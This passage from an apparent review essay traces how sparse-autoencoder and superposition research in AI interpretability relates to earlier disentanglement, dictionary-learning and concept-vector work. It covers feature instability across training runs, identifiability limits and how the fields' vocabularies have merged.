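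The other precedents overlap less with superposition research. Hinton's word-set calculation and Rosenfeld and Touretzky's capacity formula cover much of the arithmetic of sharing units, but neither includes a way to find unknown features. Network Dissection's rotation experiment tested whether single units are special before "privileged basis" became a common term for that idea. Concept-vector researchers never asked whether a layer holds more concepts than dimensions.

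Casper's complaint has more force when it concerns training legible networks. Elhage and colleagues described three strategies: build a model without superposition, find the features in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The first resembles the disentanglement project, which Casper criticised the AI-safety community for neglecting. He had wanted more work that combines training and later analysis, and Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect that reducing superposition slightly during training would add little to the loss. Training settles at an amount of superposition where the loss is lowest, so the loss is nearly flat there. If moving some distance from that point adds 1% to the loss, moving a tenth as far adds only about 0.01%. Most later work nevertheless used sparse autoencoders on finished models, which leaves the model's performance untouched but also leaves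 the researcher with whatever code the model learned.

### Warnings that came back

The clearest harm from separation would be a known problem that researchers had to discover again. The best candidate is Locatello's 2019 finding that the random seed mattered greatly and that no training measure reliably identified the best model. In 2025, the year after sparse autoencoders were applied to a commercial language model, Paulo and Belrose reported that two runs on the same data shared fewer than half of their features, and only 30% for the larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

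Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) come partly from causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables behind the data and their causal relations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they explicitly apply the impossibility theorem's reasoning to autoencoders. Any invertible change to the code that the decoder undoes leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so one solution could have separate units for speech and music while another mixes them.

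Dictionary learning theory shows that a sparsity penalty rules out many of these changes, so the argument doesn't fully transfer. Joshi and colleagues say only that several sparse solutions can score about equally well. They also cite Locatello's study as evidence that neither reconstruction error nor the number of active units can be used to choose a model. The study tested reconstruction error but not the number of active units, so applying its result to the latter is an extrapolation, though the disagreement between autoencoder runs makes it plausible.

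Other warnings came from within interpretability research. Bolukbasi and others showed in 2021 that random directions can look meaningful. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and others (2026) found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Pahde and colleagues explained in 2022 why the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing it, and *AxBench* found a similar gap in language models in 2025.

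Interpretability papers still often use one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method establishes, for instance when a paper says that a layer "encodes" a concept because a classifier can detect it there. The count depends on how one interprets such verbs, and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

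Disentanglement researchers had also overlooked an earlier warning, so the new vocabulary is not to blame for all of this. Darmois had shown in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999, that independence does not identify nonlinear factors, yet β-VAE appeared in 2017 and the impossibility theorem for disentanglement only in 2019.

Sparse autoencoder research has also adopted a remedy from disentanglement research. Locatello, Poole and colleagues showed in 2020 that pairs of images differing in only some factors can make those factors identifiable. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts in which an unknown number of concepts change. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if the pairs vary them separately. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, and the same limit applied to the image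 pairs.

### How the fields describe each other now

The divide that Casper described extends beyond disentanglement. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace a split between researchers who had long studied the internals of language-processing models and a newer, parallel community that calls its work mechanistic interpretability. They find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest requires a claim about causes, and the loosest covers the whole field of interpretability. They attribute the confusion over the term to this split.

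Recent histories mention different precursors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* begins with the 1986 work on distributed representations and continues through the probing classifiers of language processing. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, present the same period as a success story in which AI-safety researchers imported compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. They praise the speed of the work, with less than a year between the toy models and the adoption of sparse autoencoders. They omit Arora's atoms of discourse and Yun's dictionary for BERT, both of which had already brought dictionary learning into the study of neural networks. They do list what went wrong, including dictionaries that differ between runs and an ambiguous definition of "feature".

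The vocabularies have started to merge. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "disentanglement" to mean converting polysemantic signals into components that each have a single meaning, and lists sparse autoencoders as one way to do it. In 2017, a disentanglement researcher would have meant something narrower by the word.

These fields also share researchers. Martin Wattenberg coauthored the paper that introduced concept activation vectors, as well as *Toy Models of Superposition* and the 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Casper and researchers at Anthropic also coauthored that survey. Locatello, the first author of the paper with the impossibility theorem, coauthored *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with Nelson and Karaletsos. The links with concept-based work therefore predate Casper's charge, while the links with disentanglement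 became closer mostly afterwards.

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal representation learning and interpretability can help each other. Causal representation learning can specify which variables the data determine and which interventions would tell the alternatives apart. Interpretability can supply real networks in which to check whether the theory's assumptions hold, and cases where an edit unexpectedly fails. They want researchers to keep using sparse autoencoders but to constrain and evaluate them better.

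*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) combines nonlinear independent component analysis, compressed sensing and interpretability in one theory of networks trained with labels. If a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, the best encoder is linear in those variables. If it has fewer, identifiability generally fails and the encoder becomes nonlinear. Zhou proves an exception for hidden variables that determine the labels. If they are also sparse and the true measurement matrix satisfies the spark condition, dictionary learning can recover each of them perfectly. These conditions are hard to check directly for a large language model because nobody knows the matrix or the variables.
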